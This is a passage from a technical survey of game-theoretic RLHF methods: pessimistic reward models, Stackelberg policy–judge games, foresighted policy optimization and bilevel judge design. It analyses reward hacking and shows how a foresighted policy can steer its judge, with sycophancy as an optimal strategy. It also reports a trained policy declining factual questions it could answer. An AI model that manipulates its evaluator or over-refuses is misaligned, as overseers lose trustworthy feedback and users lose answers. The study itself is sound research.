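[√6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · ι + 4 · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] / (4√N),

provided that η and β shrink in proportion to 1/√N. Here N is the number of comparisons, and all scores lie between 0 and R. The factor ι grows slowly with the variety of reward models in the set and with the confidence required. The proof assumes that the true reward is in the set and that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

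The coverage coefficient C measures how badly a reward model can misjudge π's advantage over the baseline while making only small errors on the kinds of pairs in the data. Formally, it is the largest ratio, over all reward models in the set, of the error in that advantage to the root-mean-square error on those pairs. In the example, C² is 1.1 for always writing A and 11 for always writing B, an answer with a tenth as many comparisons. If π writes answers that nobody has compared with anything, C can be infinite, and the theorem then gives no guarantee relative to π.

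The coverage assumption is that C is finite for the policy the developer hopes to match. The data need not cover bad answers, because the adversary can lower the score of any answer for which there is little evidence. The constants in the bound are very large. With R = 5, C = 1 and ι = 1, the bound falls below 5, the largest possible gap, only after about 30 million comparisons. The theorem is useful for showing how the gap shrinks with more data and better coverage, but not for predicting its size.

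### From a game to two losses

The swapped problem reduces to ordinary training of a single model. For a given judge r, the policy's best response π_r earns a KL-penalized score of β log Z(x), so the adversary has to minimize

η · E_{y∼base}[β log Z(x) − r(x, y)] + L(r).

The closed form for π_r also gives r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). After substitution the log Z terms cancel, which leaves, apart from a constant,

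ηβ · E_{y∼base}[−log π_r(y|x)] + L(β log(π_r/π_ref)).

The first term is the supervised loss for imitating the baseline's answers, and the second is the DPO loss of Rafailov and colleagues. Neither term requires a separate judge. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO). In their experiments, the baseline answers are the preferred answers in the dataset.

The effect appears in an example with three answers, a, b and c, and one comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss is smallest when b has probability zero, no matter how the remaining probability is divided between a and c. A policy that writes a half the time and c the other half therefore minimizes the loss, even if c is the worst answer. The supervised term breaks the tie in favor of a.

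The measured gains were small. Liu and colleagues trained two models with about 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's on 56% and 54% of 150 test prompts, margins that chance could explain. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.2% with DPO to 23.3% with RPO for one model, and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) later found that DPO did better than RPO with a 1-billion-parameter model that wrote summaries. A judge model preferred DPO's summaries to human ones 38.8% of the time and RPO's 34.0%. The supervised term also pulls the policy toward answers already in the dataset, so the quality of those answers partly limits the policy, as it does in imitation.

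### Searching a confidence region

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, keep the adversary in the training loop and make it cheap to compute. A reward model turns each answer into a vector of features e(x, y), and its last layer scores the answer with a weighted sum of them. In their method, AdvPO, the adversary can change only these weights, φ, and only within a region around the fitted values. The region is narrow in the directions of feature space where the comparisons supply plenty of evidence and wide in the others, so the adversary can move the scores of unfamiliar answers much further than those of familiar ones. The problem is

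max over π, min over φ: E_{y∼π}[r_φ(x, y)] − E[r_φ(x, y₀)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y₀ is an acceptable answer to the same prompt, written by a person or by the initial model. Comparing the policy with these answers keeps the adversary from making the objective too pessimistic.

The inner minimum has an exact solution. Let g be the average feature vector of the policy's answers minus that of the acceptable answers. Let M be the sum of e·eᵀ over all answers in the comparison data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The worst weights lower the policy's estimated advantage by

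b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g),

where b is the radius of the region. The policy then maximizes the estimated advantage minus this amount and the KL penalty, which ordinary gradient ascent can do.

Earlier methods subtracted a separate uncertainty penalty from each answer's score, in effect giving every answer its own worst judge. AdvPO allows only one judge for the whole policy. If two answers differ from the data in opposite directions, weights that lower one answer's score raise the other's, and the two differences can cancel in g. Zhang and colleagues prove that their objective is less conservative than the penalties on separate answers. They derive the region by assuming an infinitely wide network, so it is an approximation for real models. In a test that used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth, their uncertainty estimate grew as a 7-billion-parameter model's scores moved away from the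 larger model's.

GPT-4 and human labelers evaluated the trained policies. On summarization, AdvPO won 75% of comparisons and lost 18% against PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the fitted reward model as is. Against a version of PPO that also used the acceptable answers but had no adversary, it won 55% and lost 39%, so the acceptable answers account for much of the gain. On dialogue, where the quality of the acceptable answers varied more, AdvPO won 31% of comparisons against plain PPO, lost 20% and tied the rest.

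Zhang and colleagues object that APO, the game against gold answers, still relies on the estimated reward, because its inner step trains the policy to maximize the current judge's score. This is a fair criticism of the procedure, because the judge stays fixed while the policy trains and has learned to give lower scores only to the previous policy's answers. But the order of min and max is not the cause. With gold answers as the baseline and penalties in place of hard limits, APO's min-max problem has the same form as the swapped problem of Liu and colleagues, whose solution is pessimistic under the conditions above.

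### An adversary that changes the preference data

*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Stackelberg game preference optimization, in which the adversary alters the preferences instead of the judge. As in DPO, each answer's score comes from the policy itself, through β log(π/π_ref). Each comparison has a gap ξ, the preferred answer's score minus the other's. The policy moves first and so determines the distribution of gaps across the dataset. The adversary then replaces this distribution with the worst one within Wasserstein distance ε.

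The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. If the data contain two gaps, 1 and 3, and ε is 0.5, the adversary can lower both by 0.5, or lower one by 1 and leave the other unchanged. The policy maximizes the average of log σ(ξ) under the distribution the adversary chooses.

Chu and colleagues prove that the policy's regret, meaning its shortfall from the best policy for a given distribution, is at most 2ε for every distribution within that distance. But they define performance as the average of log σ(ξ) over a given distribution of gaps, and for a fixed distribution that average is the same for every policy. The bound is therefore trivial, because regret under this definition is always zero.

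They also show that if gaps can take any value, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus ε for every policy. Adding a constant does not change which policy is best, so in this case the adversary does not change the DPO solution. Any benefit must come from the practical algorithm, which limits the range of the gaps, approximates the loss with straight line segments and uses the adversary's solution to reweight the comparisons.

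That algorithm starts from 2,000 labeled comparisons, about 3% of the dataset, and has the policy rank its own answers to new prompts over three rounds. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it reached a length-adjusted win rate of 24.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 15.4% for SPA, a similar self-labeling method without an adversary. It still reached 19.8% with ε set to zero, so about half of its lead over SPA did not depend on the adversary.

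Chu and colleagues also reversed a quarter of the initial labels to test robustness. The Mistral model's win rate fell from 26.9% to 19.7%, but the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 33.3% to 43.7%. They suggest that the noise reduced overfitting. The ten-point gain could also mean that results vary widely between runs, which would make the other differences harder to interpret.

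### Over-caution

If B is the better answer in the earlier example, the pessimistic policy without a KL penalty writes the worse one 73% of the time. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the lowest plausible reward is zero for both candidate answers. A policy that ranks answers by their lowest plausible reward then cannot identify the good one.

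Part of this problem comes from taking the minimum separately for each answer. Suppose one plausible judge gives the first answer 1 and the second 0, while another does the reverse. Each answer's minimum is 0, but a policy that writes each answer half the time scores 1/2 under either judge. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) distinguishes pessimism about whole policies from pessimism about single values and shows that pessimism about single values can be suboptimal. RPO and AdvPO start from the worst judge for the whole policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) instead takes each answer's lowest score across an ensemble of models, which is simpler but can cause this problem.

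The degree of pessimism is also adjustable. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a distribution of plausible scores for an answer and replace it with the single score

−β log E[e^(−r/β)].

A large β gives the mean of the plausible scores, and a β near zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Developers often use this variance rule for ensembles, but it can be much too harsh for other distributions. If eight of ten judges give an answer 2 points and two give it −2, the formula yields −1.60 at β = 1/4, while the variance rule yields −3.92, which is lower than any judge's score. Hahami and colleagues add that pessimism works only as well as the uncertainty estimate behind it, and judges trained on the same data can share the same mistakes.

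Xu and colleagues argue that using a KL penalty with a pessimistic judge applies caution twice. They fine-tuned a reward model to fit the human comparisons while giving its own top picks from sets of 64 samples low scores relative to a reference policy's answers. They then trained policies on this model and on an ordinary one, and used a judge model to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

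| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

The pessimistic reward model made the KL penalty unnecessary and let the policy reach about ten times the KL divergence from the reference policy. But its best result was hardly better than the ordinary model's with the penalty, so the experiment gives little evidence that moving farther from the reference policy improved the summaries.

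There is better evidence that caution need not reduce quality when a system picks the highest-scoring of many sampled answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtracted its prediction error from each answer's score. The error is large for unusual answers, so their scores drop the most. On grade-school math problems, accuracy with the ordinary reward model peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% as the number of samples grew to 512. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 samples.

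These adversaries only reinterpret the existing comparisons, so the policy's answers give them no new information. If annotators consistently favored a confident tone, the reward models that fit their choices would favor it too. New labels can correct a judge in ways that pessimism cannot. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find answers that fool a reward model, then adds them to its training data. In the example, B's record stays at 9 wins in 10 however often the policy writes B. Suppose the developer collects 90 more comparisons between B and C, and B wins 81. With 200 comparisons in all and the same η, the adversary reverses about nine of the policy's wins instead of five. Against a policy that always writes B, this lowers B's score only to 1.44, still above A's 1.39, and the pessimistic policy without a KL penalty writes only B.

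## The policy moves first and the judge retrains on its answers

In 2024, Makar-Limanov, Prakash and colleagues introduced STA-RLHF, which treats repeated retraining as a Stackelberg game with the policy as leader and the reward model as follower. Cai and colleagues describe it as a search for the Stackelberg equilibrium by nested optimization, in which the reward model trains to near convergence between policy updates.

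Gauthier and colleagues worked out what a policy should optimize as the leader. They found that standard training omits part of the leader's gradient, and they argue that this omission causes reward hacking to persist through retraining.

### The leader's gradient

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a small example of what the omitted part does. Suppose the policy's payoff is xy, which we can read as x units of flashiness at y points each. If the judge is frozen, the gradient with respect to x is y, so the policy gets flashier as long as y is positive. Suppose instead that the judge responds with one gradient step that lowers y by ηx. A policy that anticipates this step maximizes x(y − ηx), whose gradient is y − 2ηx. If y is 1 and η is 0.1, the policy stops at x = 5.

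In the full game, the leader's payoff is F(θ) = J(θ, φ\*(θ)), its KL-penalized score after the judge has retrained. A change in the policy's parameters θ affects F directly, by changing the answers, and indirectly, by changing the judge's parameters φ\*. The chain rule gives

∇F = ∇_θ J + (dφ\*/dθ)ᵀ ∇_φ J.

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the judge as frozen. The second, the steering term, multiplies the shift in the judge's parameters by the effect of that shift on the policy's score.

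The difficulty is that φ\* is the outcome of a whole training run, so there is no formula to differentiate. But if the run succeeds, it ends where the slope of the judge's loss L is zero:

∇_φ L(θ, φ\*(θ)) = 0.

This holds for every θ, so the derivative of the left side with respect to θ is also zero:

H · dφ\*/dθ + ∇²_φθ L = 0, and therefore dφ\*/dθ = −H⁻¹ ∇²_φθ L.

The matrix ∇²_φθ L describes how a change in the policy changes the slope of the judge's loss with respect to the judge's parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of that loss with respect to the same parameters, and it measures curvature. The formula uses the inverse of H because a given change in slope moves the minimum further when the curvature is lower. With one parameter, a slope change of 1 moves the minimum by 0.5 if the curvature is 2 and by 10 if it is 0.1. The formula assumes that the loss has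 a single minimum and curves upward in every direction, which is generally false for large neural networks.

The judge's loss is an average over the policy's answers, plus any regularization, and the policy affects it only by changing how often each answer appears. Gauthier and colleagues use this to rewrite the derivative as

dφ\*/dθ = E[I(x, y) · (∇_θ log π(y|x))ᵀ], with I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ ∇_φ ℓ(x, y; φ\*),

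where ℓ is the loss on a single answer. Statisticians call I an influence function. It measures how far the fitted parameters move, per unit of weight, when one answer gets slightly more weight in the training data.

Let g be the average of ∇_φ r over the policy's answers, which is the direction in the judge's parameter space that raises the policy's average score fastest. Substituting the influence function into the steering term shows that the leader should train as if each answer earned

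r(x, y) + gᵀI(x, y).

Gauthier and colleagues call this sum the implicit effective reward. The added part is the amount by which seeing more of this answer in training would lead the judge to raise its scores for the policy's answers on average. If the judge minimizes half the squared difference between its score r and the answer's true value U, the added part is

gᵀI = −(r − U) · gᵀH⁻¹∇_φ r.

Letting the judge converge between policy updates does not by itself supply the steering term. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm, Policy As Leader, that trains this way but drops the term as an approximation. Standard iterative RLHF also drops it. Without it, the policy treats the current judge as fixed, as in Nash play, however well that judge has converged.

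The steering term also does not capture sudden changes in the judge. In the earlier game between flashy and plain answers, the judge switches from strict to trusting once more than half the answers are plain. On either side of that point, a small change in the policy does not change the judge, so the steering term is zero. Gradient ascent therefore moves the policy toward flashy answers with or without the term, even though the leader's best commitment is to just over half plain answers.

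### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues call a policy myopic if its training ignores the steering term. They define alignment collapse as the failure of such a policy to reach the Stackelberg equilibrium, because it exploits the judge's errors and the judge then retrains on the resulting answers. They argue that by the time the judge has corrected one overestimate, the policy has moved on to answers the judge has not yet learned to score.

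They prove a related result for a simple case. An answer is a vector y, the judge scores it as wᵀy, and a penalty of (β/2)‖y‖² replaces the KL penalty. The myopic policy's best response is y = w/β, in the same direction as w. When the judge then trains on y, its squared-error gradient is a multiple of y, so w changes in length but not in direction. The policy therefore stays on the line through the origin and the judge's initial weights. Under conditions that include a small learning rate, it converges to a point on that line beyond the best one.

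An example that reduces each answer to one number shows why accurate retraining is not enough. Let y be an answer's level of detail, and let its true value be 10 · exp(−0.3(y − 2)²), which peaks at 10 when y is 2. The judge scores the answer as wy, and the policy maximizes that score minus a penalty of 0.1y². The policy's best response is y = 5w. The judge's best response is the w that makes its score for the policy's answer equal the answer's true value. The two best responses meet at about y = 3.96, where the true value is 3.1.

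At this equilibrium the judge makes no error on any answer that the policy gives, so checking its accuracy on those answers would reveal no problem. But the slope of its score is wrong, because the score rises with more detail while the true value falls. A policy that moves first accounts for the judge's retraining, after which the score will equal the true value at whichever level of detail the policy picks. It therefore maximizes the true value minus the cost, chooses y = 1.94 and produces an answer worth 9.99.

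This linear judge cannot represent a peak, and that limitation affects the results. Gauthier and colleagues also ran the game for 4,000 rounds with ten-dimensional answers and a neural network judge. When the judge had two hidden layers of 32 units, the myopic policy at first approached the best answer and then drifted away. This collapse largely disappeared with layers of 256 units. Increasing the number of past answers kept in the judge's training data from 1 to 500 did not reliably help, but keeping all of them let the myopic policy approach the best answer even with the small judge.

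Larger judges and full data retention may thus solve much of the problem without any foresight. Independent experiments in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) support this. They used four rounds of ordinary retraining, with a 410-million-parameter policy and judges of 70 and 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels for 1,000 prompts per round. Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round, and training each new judge on the data from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round under every design, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third.

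The policy's starting point also mattered. Restarting from the original model each round was robust, while policies that continued from the previous round's policy often failed to recover from early overoptimization. None of these runs used a steering term, so collapse is not inevitable without one. Their judges were much smaller than the model that supplied the labels, and Gauthier and colleagues found collapse most likely under that condition.

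### Foresighted policy optimization

Foresighted policy optimization (FPO) restores the missing term by training the policy on r + γ · gᵀI, where γ sets the strength of the correction. Setting γ = 1 gives the leader's true gradient.

This exact version requires the inverse Hessian. For a judge with a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries. Iterative methods can avoid writing it out, but they can be unstable. *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) studies the same gradient in a game between a policy and a critic, a model that predicts the policy's future reward. The paper found that the Hessian is often close to singular, so inverting it magnifies small errors. A standard iterative method could severely degrade performance, while a low-rank approximation was stable enough to match or beat PPO on a range of control tasks.

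Gauthier and colleagues simplify further in their relaxed version. They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, use the judge's current parameters instead of its fully retrained ones, and replace the average gradient g with the gradient of the score of the answer in question. For a judge trained on squared error, the corrected score is

r − γ · (r − U) · ‖∇_φ r‖².

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the squared gradient norm is 2. If the judge scores an answer at 8 but its true value is 3, the corrected score is 8 − 0.5 · 5 · 2 = 3. If the judge scores another answer at 4 but its true value is 6, the corrected score is 4 + 0.5 · 2 · 2 = 6. The correction reverses the ranking. It also recovers both true values, but only because γ times the squared norm is exactly 1, which does not hold in general. If the overrated answer had a squared norm of 0.4, its corrected score would be 7, still above the better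 answer's 6. If both squared norms were 4, the corrected scores would overshoot to −2 and 8.

Gauthier and colleagues tested part of this approximation in their neural-network game. At 81 points during training, they computed the correction with the inverse Hessian and again with the identity matrix. The resulting policy gradients pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. The policy's answers in that game were almost identical to one another, so g hardly differed from any single answer's gradient. The test therefore doesn't show how well replacing g works when answers vary, as they do for a language model.

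The relaxed version also requires the true value U of every answer it corrects, while the lookahead version estimates the correction from the judge's own updates. When the judge takes a gradient step of size η on an answer, the answer's score changes by about −η · (r − U) · ‖∇_φ r‖², which is η times the relaxed correction with γ = 1. A falling score suggests the judge had overrated the answer. In the example, a step of size 0.05 changes the two scores by −0.5 and +0.2, and multiplying by 10 gives the full corrections of −5 and +2. In practice, the judge has not trained on the new answers the policy is choosing among. The method uses the change in their scores between two successive versions of the judge, so it relies on the effect of training on earlier answers carrying over to new ones.

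For pairwise labels, the judge's overconfidence replaces r − U. Overconfidence is the probability the judge gives to the policy's answer beating a reference answer, minus the true probability. The lookahead version estimates it from the change in the gap between the two answers' scores.

### When foresight gives the policy the right goal

Gauthier and colleagues describe the optimal leader as naturally self-correcting. Under one set of conditions, this is exactly right. Let the judge's score be f(x, y) + b, where the intercept b is a constant that training can adjust freely, and let the judge minimize squared error against true values on the policy's own answers. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to b is zero:

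E_π[r(x, y) − U(x, y)] = 0.

The judge's average error on the policy's answers is thus zero, however crude f is. Since this holds for every policy after retraining, the leader's payoff is

F(θ) = E_π[U(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

A leader that maximizes its score after retraining therefore maximizes true quality, apart from the KL penalty.

The same result holds answer by answer. Raising b by one raises every score by one, so gᵀH⁻¹∇_φ r equals 1 for every answer. The steering term is then −(r − U), and the effective reward is r − (r − U) = U. In the extreme case where the judge is only an intercept, it gives every answer the same score. The score term in the ordinary policy gradient is then zero, and the steering term provides the whole gradient of true quality.

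This result has limited practical use because the developer needs the true values of the policy's answers to compute the steering term. A developer who has those values can reward the policy with them directly, without training a judge to score unlabeled answers.

The result also depends on conditions that ordinary RLHF does not meet. It fails with pairwise labels because the intercept cancels when the judge subtracts one score from another. Suppose the judge can tell the policy's answers from a fixed reference answer but not from one another. A policy that always scores one point above the reference wins 73% of comparisons, and the judge learns a lead of 1. A policy that scores five points above the reference half the time and two points below it the other half has a higher average lead of 1.5. But it wins only 56% of comparisons, so the judge learns a lead of 0.23. The leader gets a higher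 payoff from the first policy because the payoff now follows the win rate rather than average quality.

The result fails more seriously when the labels are wrong. The judge's average score then equals the average label, so if annotators overrate confident answers by two points, the leader maximizes quality plus a two-point bonus for confidence. Foresight removes the judge's errors relative to the labels, but not the annotators' errors. Ordinary labels for a value judge may differ from the target in this way.

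If retraining is incomplete, the leader's payoff still depends partly on the old judge's scores. Suppose retraining adjusts only the judge's intercept and removes a share κ of the average error. The leader then maximizes (1 − κ) times the average old score plus κ times the average true value. Suppose also that a flashy answer has an old score of 2 and a true value of 0, while a plain answer has an old score of 0 and a true value of 1. The leader then writes plain answers only if κ is above two thirds.

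Keeping all the old data helped the myopic policies above, but it removes the guarantee for a leader. If half of the judge's training data comes from earlier policies, only the average error over the mixture is zero, so the judge can overrate the current policy's answers on average if it underrates the older ones by the same amount. More generally, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out, a policy that the follower cannot observe is not a leader. In RLHF, the judge observes the policy only through the answers that developers choose to label.

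### When a foresighted policy steers the judge

Without these conditions, a leader can gain by making the judge worse. Suppose the judge has a single weight w and no intercept. It gives w points to an answer with a source and −w points to an answer without one. The policy can write a sourced answer with value 1 or an unsourced answer with value −7. If it always writes the sourced answer, retraining sets w = 1, and the average score and average value are both 1.

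If the policy instead writes the unsourced answer one time in six, the judge raises w to 2 to partly fit the terrible answers. Sourced answers now score 2 and unsourced ones −2, for an average of 1.33, but the average value falls to −0.33. With no KL penalty, this mixture is the leader's optimum, because the larger w also raises the scores of the sourced answers. A myopic policy would write only sourced answers, so foresight makes the outcome worse for users. With an intercept, the judge would fit both values exactly, and the policy would have no incentive to write unsourced answers.

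The gradient contains the same incentive. When the policy writes only sourced answers, the effective reward is −1 + 6 = 5 for the unsourced answer and 1 for the sourced one. The relaxed version with γ = 1 gives the unsourced answer −1 − 6 = −7, which is its true value. The two corrections have opposite signs because the exact version counts the unsourced answer's effect on the scores of all the policy's answers, while the relaxed version counts only that answer's effect on its own score. With squared error, the relaxed correction always opposes the judge's error. The relaxed version is therefore safer here than the equilibrium it approximates, and its success in an experiment would not show that true Stackelberg leaders behave well.

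An intercept gives no protection with pairwise labels. Suppose the reference answer scores zero, the sourced answer truly leads it by half a point, and the unsourced answer trails it by seven points. The policy then does best by writing the unsourced answer about one time in ten, which raises its average score from 0.50 to 0.53 but lowers its true average lead from 0.5 to −0.25. The relaxed correction is also less reliable with pairwise labels. It multiplies the judge's overconfidence by an inner product of gradients that can be negative, and when it is, the policy earns a bonus for answers that the judge overrates.

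Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge in places that answers which push the judge to overestimate them earn a bonus in the effective reward, and they describe sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its judge this way. Whether foresight corrects or manipulates the judge depends on what the judge can represent and how it learns. If the judge can fit every answer's true value, the policy gains nothing by steering it, but there is also little collapse for foresight to prevent.

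### The language-model experiment

Gauthier and colleagues tested FPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, for 500 rounds of one prompt each. In each round, the policy wrote eight candidate answers of at most 32 tokens and trained on the one with the highest selection score. In standard training, the selection score was the judge's score, and the FPO versions added their corrections to it. The judge was a smaller pretrained model that retrained only its final scoring layer, using comparisons between the selected answer and a reference answer.

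A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the model from which the policy started, served as the oracle that supplied "true" preferences. The oracle scored answers by their probability under this model, so that probability was the experiment's measure of true quality. The relaxed correction therefore resembles a KL penalty in that it favors text the starting model would write.

The trained policies then answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared their answers, with no label showing which policy wrote each one.

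| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

The relaxed version's lead is too large to be chance variation among questions, but the comparison favored it because it consulted the oracle about all eight candidates in each round, while standard training used the oracle only to label the selected one. A fairer baseline would have used the same information to pick the candidate that the oracle rated highest. Gauthier and colleagues do not report this baseline, so the lead may come from the extra labels rather than foresight.

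Caution may also explain part of it. In the sample answers, the relaxed policy declined to say whether any common vaccine permanently alters DNA, which the standard policy answered correctly. It also declined to say what share of the brain people use, which the standard policy got wrong. Qwen3.5-9B's instructions were to punish confident false statements, which rewards a policy for refusing when it might be wrong. All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so general ability did not suffer.

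The lookahead version is the better test of a practical method, because it selects answers without the oracle's help. Its advantage is small, and nearly half of its comparisons were ties. Gauthier and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.029, or about 0.057 two-sided. Each method had only one training run, so the test accounts for variation among questions but not among runs.

The lookahead estimate had the same sign as the judge's actual overconfidence for 93% of candidates, so the weak result does not seem to come from misjudging the direction of the judge's errors. The correction also changed which answer the policy trained on in 45% of rounds. But an estimate with the right sign can still be too large or too small, and its size matters when the correction has to outweigh a difference in score.

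## The judge moves first and the policy optimizes against it

In an ordinary training run, the judge moves first because the developer freezes it before the policy starts to optimize. A developer who can predict the policy's response can choose the judge based on the behavior the policy will learn. This may not be the judge that predicts human comparisons best overall, because a small error on an answer the policy will come to favor does more harm than a large error on an answer it will never write.

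The bilevel problem is

maximize over φ: G(φ, π_φ), where π_φ maximizes E_π[r_φ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here φ stands for the judge's parameters, π_φ is the policy's best response, and G is the designer's objective. G can be the average true quality of the policy's answers or the judge's success at predicting human choices between those answers. The best judge can differ between these two objectives.

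### Three ways to solve the problem

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) formulates RLHF as a bilevel problem with the judge as leader. Earlier methods refitted the reward model to comparisons of the current policy's behavior but did not account for the reward model's effect on that behavior. For RLHF, PARL sets G to the log-likelihood of human choices between pairs sampled from the best-response policy. The gradient of G therefore has one part that improves the judge's predictions on the current pairs and another that changes which pairs the policy produces.

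To change the pairs, the designer has to know how the policy's best response shifts with the judge. This is the steering term with the roles reversed, so computing it requires inverting the policy's Hessian instead of the judge's.

The algorithm takes several policy steps against the current judge, treats the resulting policy as the best response, and then takes one judge step. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that over T judge updates, the average squared gradient of G is at most proportional to 1/T. The judge therefore approaches a point where small changes no longer help, though a very different judge might still be better.

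The proof assumes smooth, bounded rewards and smooth policies. It also assumes that the policy has a single best response, that the Hessian of its objective has eigenvalues bounded away from zero, and that this objective satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. Under this condition, the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the shortfall from the maximum, so training cannot stall before reaching it. The proof also assumes exact first and second derivatives, which real training can only estimate from samples. PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods in simulated robot tasks such as walking and opening a door, where a program replaced human annotators.

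Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, avoid second derivatives. They argue that the derivative of the best response is not well defined in reinforcement learning, where the policy's objective is generally not concave. Their method chooses the judge and the policy together and adds a penalty for the policy's shortfall from its best response:

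minimize over φ and π: f(φ, π) + λ · (max over π′ of V(φ, π′) − V(φ, π)),

where f is the designer's loss and V is the policy's objective.

Suppose x is how strongly the judge rewards detail and y is how detailed the policy's answers are. The policy's shortfall is (y − x)², so its best response is y = x. The designer's loss is (y − 1)² + x². If the policy responds optimally, this loss is smallest at x = y = 0.5. The penalized problem adds λ times the shortfall to the designer's loss. With λ = 1, its solution is x = 0.33 and y = 0.67, but a policy trained against this judge would end up at y = 0.33. With λ = 10, the solution is x = 0.48 and y = 0.52, which is close to the correct one.

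The judge's step on the penalty raises the scores of answers from π and lowers those of answers from the best response. The gradient has the same form as in the maximum-likelihood derivation of the discriminator, with π replacing the gold source.

If f always lies between −C/2 and C/2, setting λ to at least C/δ ensures that an exact solution leaves the policy within δ of its best response. A larger λ makes the solution more accurate but requires smaller steps. The number of iterations needed for accuracy ε grows as λ/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The method is again only guaranteed to approach a stationary point, and the theory assumes smooth objectives and finite sets of situations and actions. The main drawback is that every judge update requires a nearly optimal policy for the current judge, which for a language model could take a full reinforcement learning run.

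Shen and colleagues compared their leader with one that took gradient steps without accounting for the follower's response. On ten randomly generated games with 100 states each, their leader received more reward. They also trained agents on three Atari games, using the games' own scores to label comparisons. Their method outperformed the original deep RLHF algorithm on two games and reached a similar score with more stable training on the third.

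Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, remove the inner problem altogether. They consider PARL's second derivatives infeasible for models with billions of parameters, but language models have an advantage over robots in that the KL-penalized best response has a closed form. Substituting it into PARL's objective, as in the derivation of DPO, leaves

maximize over θ: E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))].

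This is the DPO objective, except that the pairs come from π_θ instead of a fixed dataset. The gradient is the DPO gradient plus a term for the effect of θ on which pairs appear, and both parts need only first derivatives. The derivation assumes that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts and that someone labels the new pairs. In one variant, the policy labels the pairs itself, using a mix of the preferences implied by its probabilities and those in the original data.

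Ding and colleagues say the extra term encourages exploration by pushing toward pairs that differ as much as possible. The term can also move the solution away from people's true preferences. Suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often, people prefer A 88% of the time, and β is 1. The true score gap is then two points, and a policy trained on it writes A 88% of the time. But 79% of the pairs it produces consist of two identical answers, on which no judge can predict better than chance. A judge with a gap of only 1.1 points leads the policy to write A 75% of the time. This produces more mixed pairs, which are easier to predict, so the average prediction loss falls from 0.62 to 0.59. The bilevel solution is therefore a judge that understates the preference. Without the extra term, training would settle at the true gap. The problem comes from the choice of G, which rewards the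 judge for producing easy comparisons, and PARL's version of RLHF uses the same G.

SAIL's running time depends on the variant. Relabeling pairs from the existing dataset took 12% more time than DPO, generating and self-labeling new answers took 86% more, and having a separate reward model label them took 189% more. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers was 39.1% after DPO and 50.4% after SAIL with self-labeled new answers. The main comparison was with DPO on a fixed dataset, so it does not separate the gain from the extra gradient term from the gain from training on fresh answers.

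Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, supplied the convergence analysis that SAIL lacked. They study log-linear policies, which resemble a language model with only its last layer trained. Near the starting point, the objective is strongly concave, so it has one peak and gradient ascent can find it. Their condition for this covers only policies whose implied preferences between any two answers lie between about 41% and 59%. Farther out, the objective can flatten. In the example above, a policy that writes almost nothing but B produces almost no mixed pairs, so its gradient is close to zero even though B is the worse answer.

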